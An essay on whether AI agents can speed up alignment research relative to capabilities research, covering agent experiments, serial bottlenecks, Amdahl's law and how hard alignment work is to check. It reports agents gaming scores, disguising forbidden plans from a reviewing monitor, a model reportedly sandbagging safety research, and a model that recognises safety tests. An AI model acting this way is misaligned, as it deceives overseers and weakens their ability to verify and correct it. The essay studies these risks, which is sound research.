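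The researchers also tested whether human ideas would help the agents. The 30 runs given a human proposal as a starting point did about as well as the 30 left to choose their own direction. In April, by contrast, different starting points had helped a lot, and agents without them had quickly settled on similar ideas. Vague directions that lead agents to try different ideas may be more useful than one detailed proposal, but in the August study even five different proposals, one for each agent, made no difference. These results apply only once somebody has chosen the problem and built the benchmarks, so they don't show that agents can decide without people which alignment failures are worth studying.

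### A weaker model working on a stronger one

In most of the August study, a very capable model fixed much weaker ones, but the safety loop requires each generation of AI to help align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues made a first attempt at this by giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to align. Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to Sonnet 5's 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The early version had received some training on alignment-related data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

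Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples, made from simple templates and public datasets.

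Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the safety loop, and the result is impressive. It is still some way from showing that an agent could replace Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 picked its solution using the Petri audit, the same audit that produced the 65% score. Anthropic's full training also has to address many problems besides these ten. The researchers did not test whether long further training on other tasks would undo the improvement.

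Anthropic's summary describes the solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production procedure. The paper instead compares it with two published training recipes for open models, which used between about a hundred and several hundred times as many examples. Both figures compare amounts of training data. They don't measure how much faster the research was, because they leave out the time people spent developing the methods.

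The researchers looked for cheating more systematically than in April. A monitor read the records of 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and the researchers confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). Some of these attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. In 26, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by luck. In ten, it copied the format of a benchmark in its training data, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing model. None of the 39 produced a method that the paper reports as a success.

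The 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitor caught. Another copy of Opus 4.8, the same model that was doing the research, made the final checks, and Anthropic is only cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases. The monitor worked as well as it did partly because the agents tended to state their intentions in their reasoning, which future models may not do.

### When there is no score to improve

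Much research can't be scored until someone decides what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' results as they would any other submission.

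One question was about the personas of language models (the characters they present) and how far people can control them. It is close to alignment research, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had worked on it. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running Claude Opus 4.8, and extra chips for experiments.

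The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the reviewers gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' first hypotheses were sensible and similar to those the human authors had started with. The agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them when the results were poor, and moved to less ambitious ideas. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

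The agents also made poor use of criticism. Each could ask an AI reviewer to assess its paper, and over about fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents needed to rethink their experiments, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

The experiment was not a complete failure. The personas agent found, for example, that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, which the original authors thought was potentially interesting. Kirgis and colleagues also did not find agents misrepresenting results to make their papers look better, and the agents tended to drop attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

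Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Publication at NeurIPS is also a high standard, and some useful alignment research is more routine. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using different software and found almost all the same weaknesses. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5, which may do better.

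Opus 4.8 was also the model used in most of the August study, so a difference in the model can't explain why it succeeded there and failed here. The main differences were the task the researchers gave it and how they judged the result. With benchmarks, it could try about 150 methods and keep the best, but an open question required it to recognise for itself that an approach wasn't working and think of a better one.

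### A benchmark that does not exist yet

A broad set of alignment tasks, scored the same way for every model, would make it easier to see what agents can do and how quickly they are improving. In November 2026, frmsaul (2026), a user of the online forum LessWrong, proposed such a benchmark in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*. AISafetyResearchBench is so far only a proposal, so it has no scores. Existing benchmarks are narrower. AuditBench, for example, tests techniques for finding hidden problems in models.

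The proposal is to collect tasks with a numerical result that anyone can check, such as making a model more resistant to jailbreaks. Researchers could then see which tasks to delegate to which model. Low scores might also reveal that a model is deliberately holding back on safety research, as frmsaul says OpenAI recently caught GPT-6 Astra doing. The author also hopes that a public leaderboard would push companies to compete to have the best safety research assistant.

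Such a benchmark could help raise β by giving developers something to train towards, but it would not measure β. As frmsaul acknowledges, people would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, and some problems are hard to quantify, including whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

### From these results to the alignment multiplier

Neither of the two Anthropic studies measures how much faster the field would go, so they don't establish a large alignment multiplier. The April study compares the quality of two results. A PGR of 0.97 is about four times 0.23, but that does not mean the agents worked four times as fast. Measuring the speed-up would require finding out how long people would take to reach 0.97, which nobody has tried to do.

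In the August study, the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass proposals that people had spent up to eight hours on. Dividing eight by 6.4 gives a speed-up of 1.25, but this means very little because the agents' hours included training and testing their methods and the people's hours did not.

The difference in cost is much larger. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent costs about $4 an hour, excluding the chips used for training, and they paid people $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, while one proposal that took a person eight hours would cost $1,200. Labour this cheap could greatly speed up research if there is enough work that agents can do.

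Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent could take over a whole project, and it could not do so for either of their two questions. This doesn't mean the speedup multiplier is 1, because a researcher who kept control of the questions and left the engineering to an agent might still save weeks. The experiment did not test that way of working.

The alignment multiplier covers all of the field's work, including choosing problems, building benchmarks, checking results and working out what they mean. Suppose agents did 30% of this work without using any human time, and people spent the hours they saved on the rest. People would have 70% of the work left, so the field would move 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast. At 60% it would move 2.5 times as fast, and at 90% ten times. With a capability multiplier of 4, these speeds give a β of about 0.14, 0.5 and 3. The two Anthropic studies show that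 agents can do some of the work very well and cheaply, but not how large that share is.

Even a large alignment multiplier would not necessarily mean a high β, because the same skills speed up capabilities research. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents improved AI systems, as measured by a fixed score. In one, the agents beat a human record for training a small language model quickly.

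The informal poll of Anthropic's alignment managers, which put the multiplier m between about 1.1 and 1.3, was much cruder than any of these experiments. But it covered all of their teams' work, including what agents could not do, so it is a better guide to m than the agents' scores. The poll dates from late 2025, before Anthropic published either study, and m may well have risen since.

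## Work that extra labour cannot shorten

The simple model of preparation treats all alignment work as interchangeable. This is roughly right for running experiments, but not for serial work, where each step has to be finished before the next can start and extra researchers can't speed it up. If much of alignment research is serial, AI could add a huge number of researcher-years in a short time and still leave the problem unsolved.

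### Soares's 25-year problems

Nate Soares of MIRI illustrated the worry with a toy model in 2022. Suppose aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI about as capable as people in all areas) takes 1,000 researcher-years. Researchers can do 900 of them in parallel, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 fall into four pieces of 25 years each. Different people can work on the pieces at the same time, but each piece takes at least 25 years, however many people work on it.

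If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish all four pieces. If something brings it forward by two years, only 24 are left and all four remain unfinished, even if the same event completes all 900 years of parallel work overnight. Soares was responding to researchers who defended work that made AI more capable by arguing that it helped alignment even more. He thought they were giving up scarce serial time to get through parallel work that had time to spare.

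When β is 1, the simple model gives 12,000 researcher-years, which is twelve times what Soares's example requires. But the field would still fail if dangerous systems arrived in two years.

The numbers are invented, though Soares considered 25 years optimistic. He expects such long pieces because of how maths and science have developed. He thinks alignment needs the right concepts for thinking about minds, and that researchers rarely find the right ones at the first attempt. A field often grows up around a slightly wrong framing. Progress then has to wait for a new generation who know the old methods well enough to see what is confusing and are young enough to look for another approach. Soares sees this pattern in analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics. Other advances, such as Einstein's general relativity, seem to him to need one person to rethink the basics for years. He argued that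 if alignment needs three rounds of new framings, five years won't be enough however large the field becomes.

Thousands of people, by contrast, can observe the behaviour of current models at the same time. Soares placed much of today's alignment research between these two kinds of work.

One reader objected that his examples came from maths and theory, which are unusually serial. Engineering parallelises much better, as the rapid technological progress of wartime suggests. Another reader replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but agreed that a huge number of engineers could work in parallel once somebody does. Parts of the field have reached that stage. People already knew how to define and measure the ten failures that Anthropic's agents reduced in August 2026. The dispute is about whether misalignment in a superhuman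 system will also be something people know how to define and measure.

The toy model also assumes that people must finish the theory before AGI arrives. If a less rigorous craft of alignment is good enough for the first human-level systems, people could hand the unfinished parts to those systems, which is the idea behind the alignment MVP. How quickly AI can do serial work would then matter.

### Faster researchers as well as more of them

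Hiring gives a company more researchers, whereas AI can also give it faster ones. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an imaginary company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human and 50 times as fast, partly because they work around the clock. A commenter on the post estimated the gain from numbers alone, using the harshest penalty for parallel work they had seen. Under that penalty, having 50 times as many workers would be worth only as much as having workers about five times as fast (50^0.4).

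Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's productivity claim for one of its models, separates the two effects. Serial labour acceleration is how many times faster a company's staff would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. Parallel labour acceleration is how many times more staff the company would need. A fourfold serial acceleration is worth much more than a fourfold parallel one. The informal poll of Anthropic's alignment managers measured the parallel kind, because the managers were asked how many staff they would give up. If m was up to 1.3, as the poll suggested, the teams were getting up to 1.3 times as many researcher-years, but they would not have finished a long chain of steps faster by the same factor.

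If they never had to wait, researchers who worked five times as fast could finish one of Soares's 25-year pieces in five years, and at 50 times the speed they could finish it in six months. But if half of the 25 years is spent waiting for things that AI doesn't speed up, the piece still takes researchers working five times as fast 15 years, with 12.5 years of waiting and 2.5 years of work. Working 50 times as fast shortens the total only to 12 years and nine months. If dangerous systems were five years away, researchers working at that speed would finish in time only if waiting made up less than about 18% of the original 25 years.

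The theoretical work that worries Soares most may involve the least waiting. A commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of a forecast of very fast AI progress, expects that pure mathematics done without any computing power would advance more than 1,000 times faster if someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them at 1,000 times normal speed. A field staffed by AIs also wouldn't have to wait a human generation for fresh minds, because developers train new models every few months. But the new models learn from the field's existing literature and might pick up its mistaken framings. The main doubt about theory is therefore whether AI can come up with good enough ideas.

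### What researchers have to wait for

A large training run for a leading model can last months, and researchers who think faster don't make it finish sooner. The agents in Anthropic's two studies hardly met this problem, because they mostly worked on small models. Testing whether a method works on a leading model takes much longer. Training runs may not have to take this long, however. One participant in the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* thinks that if companies had always been very short of time, they would have learned to spread the first and longest stage of training over many more chips and finish it in a day.

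Computing power for experiments is also scarce. Interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine replacing every employee with 30 digital copies that each think 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times as much labour. The interviewers concluded that a shortage of computing power would probably still hold progress back.

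Redwood Research offers a rough formula for the size of this effect:

research speed = L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is how many times as fast the staff work, and C is how many times as much computing power they have for experiments. If the staff work four times as fast with the same chips, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. The exponents are guesses. The post also lists 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible exponents for labour, which would make research 1.5 or 2.6 times as fast.

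The formula describes capabilities research, and alignment research may depend less on computing power. One commenter on *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* couldn't think of any safety experiment approaching the scale of training a leading model. Another thought people could in principle solve a large part of alignment by theory alone. If the exponent on labour were 0.8 for alignment research, an arbitrary figure, staff working four times as fast would make the research go about three times as fast. β would then be about 1.8, so a shortage of chips would help alignment research gain on capabilities research.

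There is also evidence against this. An Anthropic paper quoted in the same discussion estimates that finding all the interpretable features inside Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more computing power than training the model did. One participant adds that Anthropic says it needs to build leading models to do safety research on them. If so, alignment experiments will become more expensive as the models grow.

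People cause delays too. Claude's sessions already spend most of their time waiting for human input, and faster agents won't make people read faster. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, argues more broadly that automated alignment research depends on building up institutions, and that structural barriers hold it back more than any lack of intelligence in the models. If that is right, forecasters are wrong to expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months just because AI will be very capable by then.

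Some evidence can't be gathered until the next model exists. Chen and colleagues note that people have to revise alignment benchmarks for each model, because the old tasks are too easy for more capable ones. Image recognition provides an earlier example. People can't interpret the patterns a small network learns to detect in pictures of handwritten digits, but they can interpret most of those a much deeper network learns from photographs. Researchers who had only the small network could not have discovered this.

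Faster capabilities research shortens the wait for the next model, though not the wait for a human reviewer. But it also leaves researchers less time to use what they learn. At ten times today's pace, alignment researchers would see new evidence ten times as often, but if people took two months to respond to it, capabilities would advance in that time as much as they now do in 20 months.

### Amdahl's law

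Engineers have a formula for how far the slow parts of a process limit the whole. Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up, S, when a share p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI speeds up 90% of capabilities research by a factor of 50, S is 1/(0.1 + 0.018), or about 8.5. If it speeds up only 60% of alignment research by the same factor, S is 1/(0.4 + 0.012), or about 2.4. These are the capability and alignment multipliers, so β is (2.4 − 1)/(8.5 − 1), or about 0.19. Twenty years of capabilities progress would take less than two and a half years, and 600 alignment researchers would do about 3,400 researcher-years of work in that time, compared with 12,000 over 20 years without AI. Infinitely fast AI wouldn't help, because the multipliers would rise to 10 and 2.5 and β would fall to 0.17.

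This example gives a low β only because it assumes that capabilities research has fewer delays. Capabilities researchers also wait for training runs, chips and one another. The table shows β for other combinations, still assuming that AI speeds up its share of the work 50-fold.

| Share of alignment research that AI speeds up | 60% of capabilities research | 75% of capabilities research | 90% of capabilities research |
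|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| 75% | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 5.2 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

β is 1 when the two shares are equal, however large they are. Nobody has measured the shares. Capabilities research probably loses more time to scarce chips, and alignment research probably loses more to human judgement and missing evidence, so it is uncertain even which share is larger.

Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* applies the same principle to science as a whole, where data agreements, hiring, visas and peer review can each take months or years and AI improves almost none of them. Alignment researchers avoid some of these delays because they study computer programs. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* is much more hopeful. It predicts that safety research will speed up by a factor of three to five, and then by ten or more once models can repeat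 the research cycle several times on their own. If AI does its share of the work 50 times as fast, that share must be about 68% for a threefold speed-up, 82% for a fivefold one and 92% for a tenfold one.

Very large speed-ups are possible only if AI accelerates almost all of the work. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticises a forecast that AI will make AI research 25 times as fast once it can do the job of the best human researcher, and 250 times as fast once it is vastly better. For a 250-fold speed-up, everything that AI doesn't accelerate must add up to less than 0.4% of the original work. The paper argues that this is unlikely because AI research involves so many different activities, and that Amdahl's law is often an obstacle even to a twofold speed-up.

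A reply in *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* points out that the forecast defines each stage by the AI's weakest relevant skill, so an AI that was still bad at some essential part of research would not count as having reached the stage. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the critic admitted misunderstanding the definition but still found such large speed-ups hard to believe. The definition accounts for gaps in the AI's skills, but it doesn't shorten training runs.

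Amdahl's law can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that researchers keep working the same way. If thinking becomes fast but experiments stay slow, they can think more and run only the most informative experiments. The forecast argues that an AI with very good judgement about which experiments to run could more than double the pace of research, even if each experiment took as long as before.

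### What happened when programmers sped up

Two studies of software development show what happens when AI speeds up one stage of a process and people still do the later ones. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who had adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who used all the tools made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, the packaged versions of a program. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately but their total use did not.

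The 180% and 30% figures cover slightly different tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, because these agents cannot release software directly. The gap between code written and software released is just as clear for agents that work alongside a developer, which led to 741% more lines of code, 65% more proposed changes and 20% more releases.

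Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version, with one AI input, A, and one human input, H, that count equally, the relationship would be:

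output = (½A^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. With unlimited A, it rises by only 26%. These gains are smaller than Amdahl's law would suggest because, under that law, people can spend the hours they save on the remaining work, while this calculation holds human effort at the later stage constant.

People can also remove a human bottleneck by doing less of the human work. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted. After ten months, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. AI may account for only part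 of this increase. The researchers' main estimate is that it multiplied each developer's output by about 1.46, although they could not settle the exact figure because developers chose when to start using it.

The company as a whole was now producing 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company dealt with this mostly by automating review. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%.

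Quality did not obviously suffer. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures are coarse and would miss many defects. Human review did not limit output in this case, because the company was willing to skip much of the review.

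Other companies face the same choice. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that AI-assisted coding is outpacing human reviewers across organisations, and that tired reviewers may skim or skip changes. Some developers want people involved at every step, while the company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

An alignment team could also raise m by reviewing less, but it would risk trusting more wrong results. A failed alignment method may not give the kind of warning that software companies get when a program crashes or a customer complains.

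Neither study compares alignment research with capabilities research. Both fields depend heavily on software, so a bottleneck in reviewing code could slow them equally and leave β unchanged.

### Whether researchers' efforts add up

Extra researchers may repeat one another's work, but the simple model assumes that each contributes as much as the last. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* suggests that 1,000 AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times each. Some of the agents in Anthropic's April study did converge on the same ideas.

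Human and AI work may also combine in a more complicated way than by addition. The forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two views. On the additive view, alignment requires a certain amount of research, humans do some of it, AI does more, and only the sum matters. On the multiplicative view, humans increasingly direct and judge AI's work, and how much they get out of it depends on their own understanding of the problem.

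Suppose humans do 3,000 researcher-years of work before dangerous systems arrive and AI does 9,000. If a shorter timeline halves the human part and leaves AI's part unchanged, the total falls by an eighth, from 12,000 to 10,500. But if AI's useful output is proportional to human understanding, and understanding is proportional to the years people have spent on the problem, the same loss also halves what AI achieves. Calendar time before automation would then be especially valuable, even though people do much less research in those years than AI does later.

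One commenter on the post doubts that human expertise will be the main limit for long. The commenter expects that developers will more often lack a safe way to use their most powerful models, and so favours work on supervision, such as monitoring a model's reasoning or having models debate one another. Better supervision would help with every alignment problem, whereas expertise helps mainly with one. Another participant replied that the fundamental research has to come first, because nobody can yet estimate scientifically how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, and without such estimates developers cannot know when their supervision is good enough.

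Another suggestion from the discussion was that, before AI takes over most of the research, people could work not only on supervision and problems that AI will do little to speed up, but also on problems that a few years of human effort would make easier to automate. In terms of Amdahl's law, the latter would increase the share of alignment research that AI can speed up. If that share rose from 60% to 75% while the share for capabilities research stayed at 90%, β would nearly double, from 0.19 to 0.37.

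## Whether alignment work can be checked as well as capabilities work

How much of alignment research AI can speed up depends largely on how well people can check the results. Carlsmith explains that if developers have a reliable score for a task, they can train an AI on it directly. Even without training on it, they can use the score to compare models, prompts and tools, and improve the system step by step. Agents did well in Anthropic's August study, where they had scores to improve, but badly on Kirgis and colleagues' open questions, where they had none.

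Checking can fail even if the AI has no hidden objective. The AI may be sycophantic and produce work that appeals to the biases of whoever judges it. It may cheat, for instance by getting around the tests a program is supposed to pass. Or the people judging the work may not know how to evaluate it.

People rarely judge research by the work alone. They can check a string theory textbook by working through its claims, but they can also consider its authors' reputations and who reviewed it. A manager who reads an employee's code might catch honest mistakes but miss deliberately hidden bugs, which is good enough if the manager has reason to trust the employee. People have less evidence about an AI's trustworthiness than about a colleague's, so they have to examine its work more closely to be equally sure of it.

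### Scores, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people judge it. In one kind, which he calls "number go up", people only have to check whether a clear numerical measure has improved. Capabilities research is known for such measures. A standard one is cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting internet text. Alignment research also has some, such as how often a model cheats or gives way to a user's mistaken belief.

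In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was worth doing, what its result means and what to try next. Biologists and physicists have nevertheless made steady progress and mostly agree on what they have learned. Carlsmith credits this to experiments, which test ideas against the facts, and to mathematics, where people are fairly good at telling whether an argument is correct. Fields that lack one of these tend to do worse. Economists, for example, often can't run controlled experiments.

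Much capabilities research is normal science too. Researchers have to decide which experiments to run on scarce chips and how to explain surprising results. In an example from alignment, Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways. No single number shows why this happened, but researchers can test what each explanation predicts about other kinds of training. They can also read and alter everything inside a model, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Carlsmith therefore expects such alignment research to be about as easy to check as biology or physics.

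That leaves conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where people disagree far more persistently than scientists do. Examples in alignment include proposing a safety method before any model is capable enough to try it on, working out how a model might come to pursue a hidden objective, and combining many pieces of evidence into a judgement that a system is safe. Carlsmith gives no example from capabilities work. The closest may be an overall plan for building AGI, but developers can test such a plan by carrying it out.

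Carlsmith's definition of conceptual research depends on how people can check an idea, not on how much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't meet the definition because it made predictions that astronomers could test. Research can also stop being conceptual. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed that AIs could debate each other in front of a human judge. Nobody could try this properly with the models of the time, but researchers can now.

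Stating alignment work mathematically makes only part of it easier to check. A computer can confirm that a theorem about agents follows from its assumptions, but not that the definition of "agent" captures what people are worried about. Carlsmith says in a footnote that much of the value of formal alignment work is supposed to lie in the definitions, so he counts that part as conceptual.

The field's history suggests that argument can be a weak check on alignment claims. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that effective altruists spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher. Yudkowsky said that people couldn't tell which of them was right, even though neither was trying to deceive anyone.

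It is less clear that conceptual research will be hard to automate. Carlsmith already found the leading models of 2025 better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and conceptual work doesn't require waiting for experiments. Philosophers also agree fairly well on which papers are good, even when they disagree about the conclusions, so developers could train an AI to write good papers without settling the debates. But this would train it to meet the standards of a field that has left most of its big questions open.

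### Who chooses the number

In *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Forethought, divides alignment work somewhat differently, into empirical research, conceptual research and direct work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once the goal is settled. Conceptual research means working out what the goal should be, how to reach it and how to measure progress. Direct work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by inspecting its training data or supervising it during training.

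He expects AI companies to automate the empirical part of alignment research without special effort, because it needs largely the same skills as capabilities research. He therefore sees no need for people worried about alignment to speed this up. In the simple model, β should be close to 1 for this part, or above 1 if alignment experiments need fewer chips.

Cotton-Barratt treats designing benchmarks and other measures as separate from empirical research, although the same people usually do both today. He says it is often the hardest part of their work. Companies could plausibly automate everything else and leave this design work to people, because there is no score for whether a benchmark measures the right thing. In Anthropic's August study, people built the benchmarks and agents did most of the other work.

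If experiments become easy to run before good measures become easy to design, good measures become more valuable. Cotton-Barratt therefore wants people to spend more time specifying what agents should measure. He also suggests ways to help AI with conceptual research, such as collecting examples of good work to train on or building benchmarks. Building a benchmark partly raises the same problem of designing a good measure, since somebody would have to decide what kind of thinking should score well.

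Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at individual tasks. He thinks AI will automate a task sooner if the output is easy to check, the task can be specified well, feedback comes quickly, training data is plentiful, and the task doesn't draw on many fields at once. Carrying out a specified experiment does well on all five criteria. In March 2026, he expected AI to take over nearly all such work in alignment within 6 to 12 months.

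Africa thinks the real bottleneck is turning a vague worry into a precise question. For example, to test models for deceptive alignment (behaving well in training to pursue other aims later), researchers need a definition exact enough to write a test for and reason to believe that the test measures what they intend. In three of the five research agendas he considered, researchers had not yet found the right precise questions. AI can suggest twenty possible definitions, but he did not expect that within 18 months it would replace the person who chooses between them. He guessed that AI would make this work about twice as fast, but admitted that he had hardly any quantitative evidence.

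Even a twofold speed-up would matter. In the previous section's example, where AI made 60% of alignment research 50 times as fast, β was about 0.19. If AI also made the remaining 40% twice as fast, the field would move about 4.7 times as fast instead of 2.4:

1/(0.6/50 + 0.4/2) ≈ 4.7

β would then be about 0.5, provided that the remaining 10% of capabilities research got no faster. But capabilities researchers have vague questions of their own. If AI helped them equally with that 10%, capabilities research would go about 14.7 times as fast and β would be only about 0.27.

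Direct work could be easier to speed up, because much of it is reading. AI can inspect far more training data than people can, and companies already train models partly on feedback from other models. As an extreme case, Cotton-Barratt imagines a system that already cares about being aligned, is honest with itself, and reviews each change to its own values before accepting it. Such a system could apply all its intelligence to the task, but only if it started out sufficiently aligned, and he grants that people would struggle to be confident that it had. Direct work therefore still depends on someone being able to measure alignment.

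### Feedback that is safe to collect

The difficulty of checking alignment work could be temporary, and better benchmarks may solve it. The case for a deeper difference from capabilities work is that a misleading benchmark may be harder to recover from in alignment. A company that optimises for a misleading capabilities benchmark will eventually notice, because its model disappoints customers and brings in less money, and it can then train another. Alignment researchers who optimise for a misleading benchmark may learn of their mistake only when a powerful system acts against them, and they may not get another attempt.

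*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, the most direct way to learn whether a drug works is to give it to patients, but if it fails, they may die. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but a drug that works there may not work in people.

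For capabilities, the note describes how a company could train an AI to make money by rewarding it for increasing the value of a virtual trading account, then of a real one, and finally of a whole company by any legal means. Each goal is closer to what the company wants than the last and carries more financial and legal risk, but none of the steps is very large. Even with the final goal, an irresponsible company could probably try more than once. Vague tasks fit this scheme too. For example, it's hard to say whether a research idea is good, but good ideas eventually lead to better models.

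Alignment may have no such series of steps. The most direct test would be to release a superintelligence that might be misaligned and see what happens. A safe alternative is to reward research that looks good to human judges, but an AI could learn to satisfy the judges without solving the problem. The note claims only that collecting feedback on capabilities research is fairly safe. Automating that research could still produce a misaligned system.

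Carlsmith agrees that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over the world if it could. He thinks experiments can still be useful, because people often predict behaviour they have never observed. For example, someone who knows Bob well can be confident, before handing him a butcher's knife, that he won't stab anyone with it. The analogy works only if having the knife doesn't change Bob much. An AI might behave differently once it could take over, especially if it had been waiting for the chance.

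The dispute therefore depends partly on how much models change from one generation to the next. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can check their predictions many times as capabilities grow, and should find mistakes while they are still small. A commenter on the note is fairly optimistic because AI progress has so far been fast but continuous. If capabilities jump instead, researchers may learn little about the next system from the last safe test.

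### Faking good behaviour and faking ability

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) uses the term "asymmetric speedup" to describe how automation could help capabilities research much more than alignment research. Lermen first argues that alignment mostly lacks the clean measures that capabilities have. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the best model scored around 20% when the benchmark came out in 2024, and several had passed 85% by early 2026. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a model would seek power or accept correction.

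Capabilities benchmarks can also be flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Its audit had found that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the hardest problems had faulty tests, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. These flaws did limited harm because people had other ways to check progress. Developers had still built models that were much better at coding by then, and their customers could tell.

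Lermen's second argument is that a model can fake good behaviour when it recognises a safety test, but can't fake solving a maths problem that is beyond it, at least if someone checks the answer. When Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model, the model mentioned in about 1% of transcripts that it might be in a test, but probes of its internal workings detected signs that it recognised one in 29%. When researchers suppressed the internal pattern involved, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

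This means that some safety tests make models look better than they are. It is also a success for alignment research, because the probes detected something that was not apparent from the model's output. Researchers can now test whether such probes work on other models and whether suppressing the pattern makes the tests more accurate. AI agents are good at this sort of experiment, so they can work on part of the problem Lermen describes, but only as long as the probes keep working as models improve.

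Third, Lermen argues that alignment researchers must answer questions that capabilities researchers can ignore. They have to say what it means for a system to be aligned, and how it should behave when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions. He adds that the asymmetry could reinforce itself, because people will need AI to oversee the enormous output of automated researchers, and a trustworthy AI overseer is one of the things alignment research is supposed to produce.

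Capabilities research also depends on judgement. An AI that tells researchers what they want to hear could give them a bad plan for building AGI, and agents that cheat on coding tests waste computing power. These problems slow capabilities research as well as alignment research, so developers have a strong reason to solve them. Businesses that want AI to design products, plan strategy or look for cancer treatments also need ways to judge work that has no obvious score. Carlsmith finds this somewhat reassuring, because if AI can do first-rate biology, somebody will have worked out how to judge scientific work that is hard to score, and alignment researchers may be able to use the same techniques.

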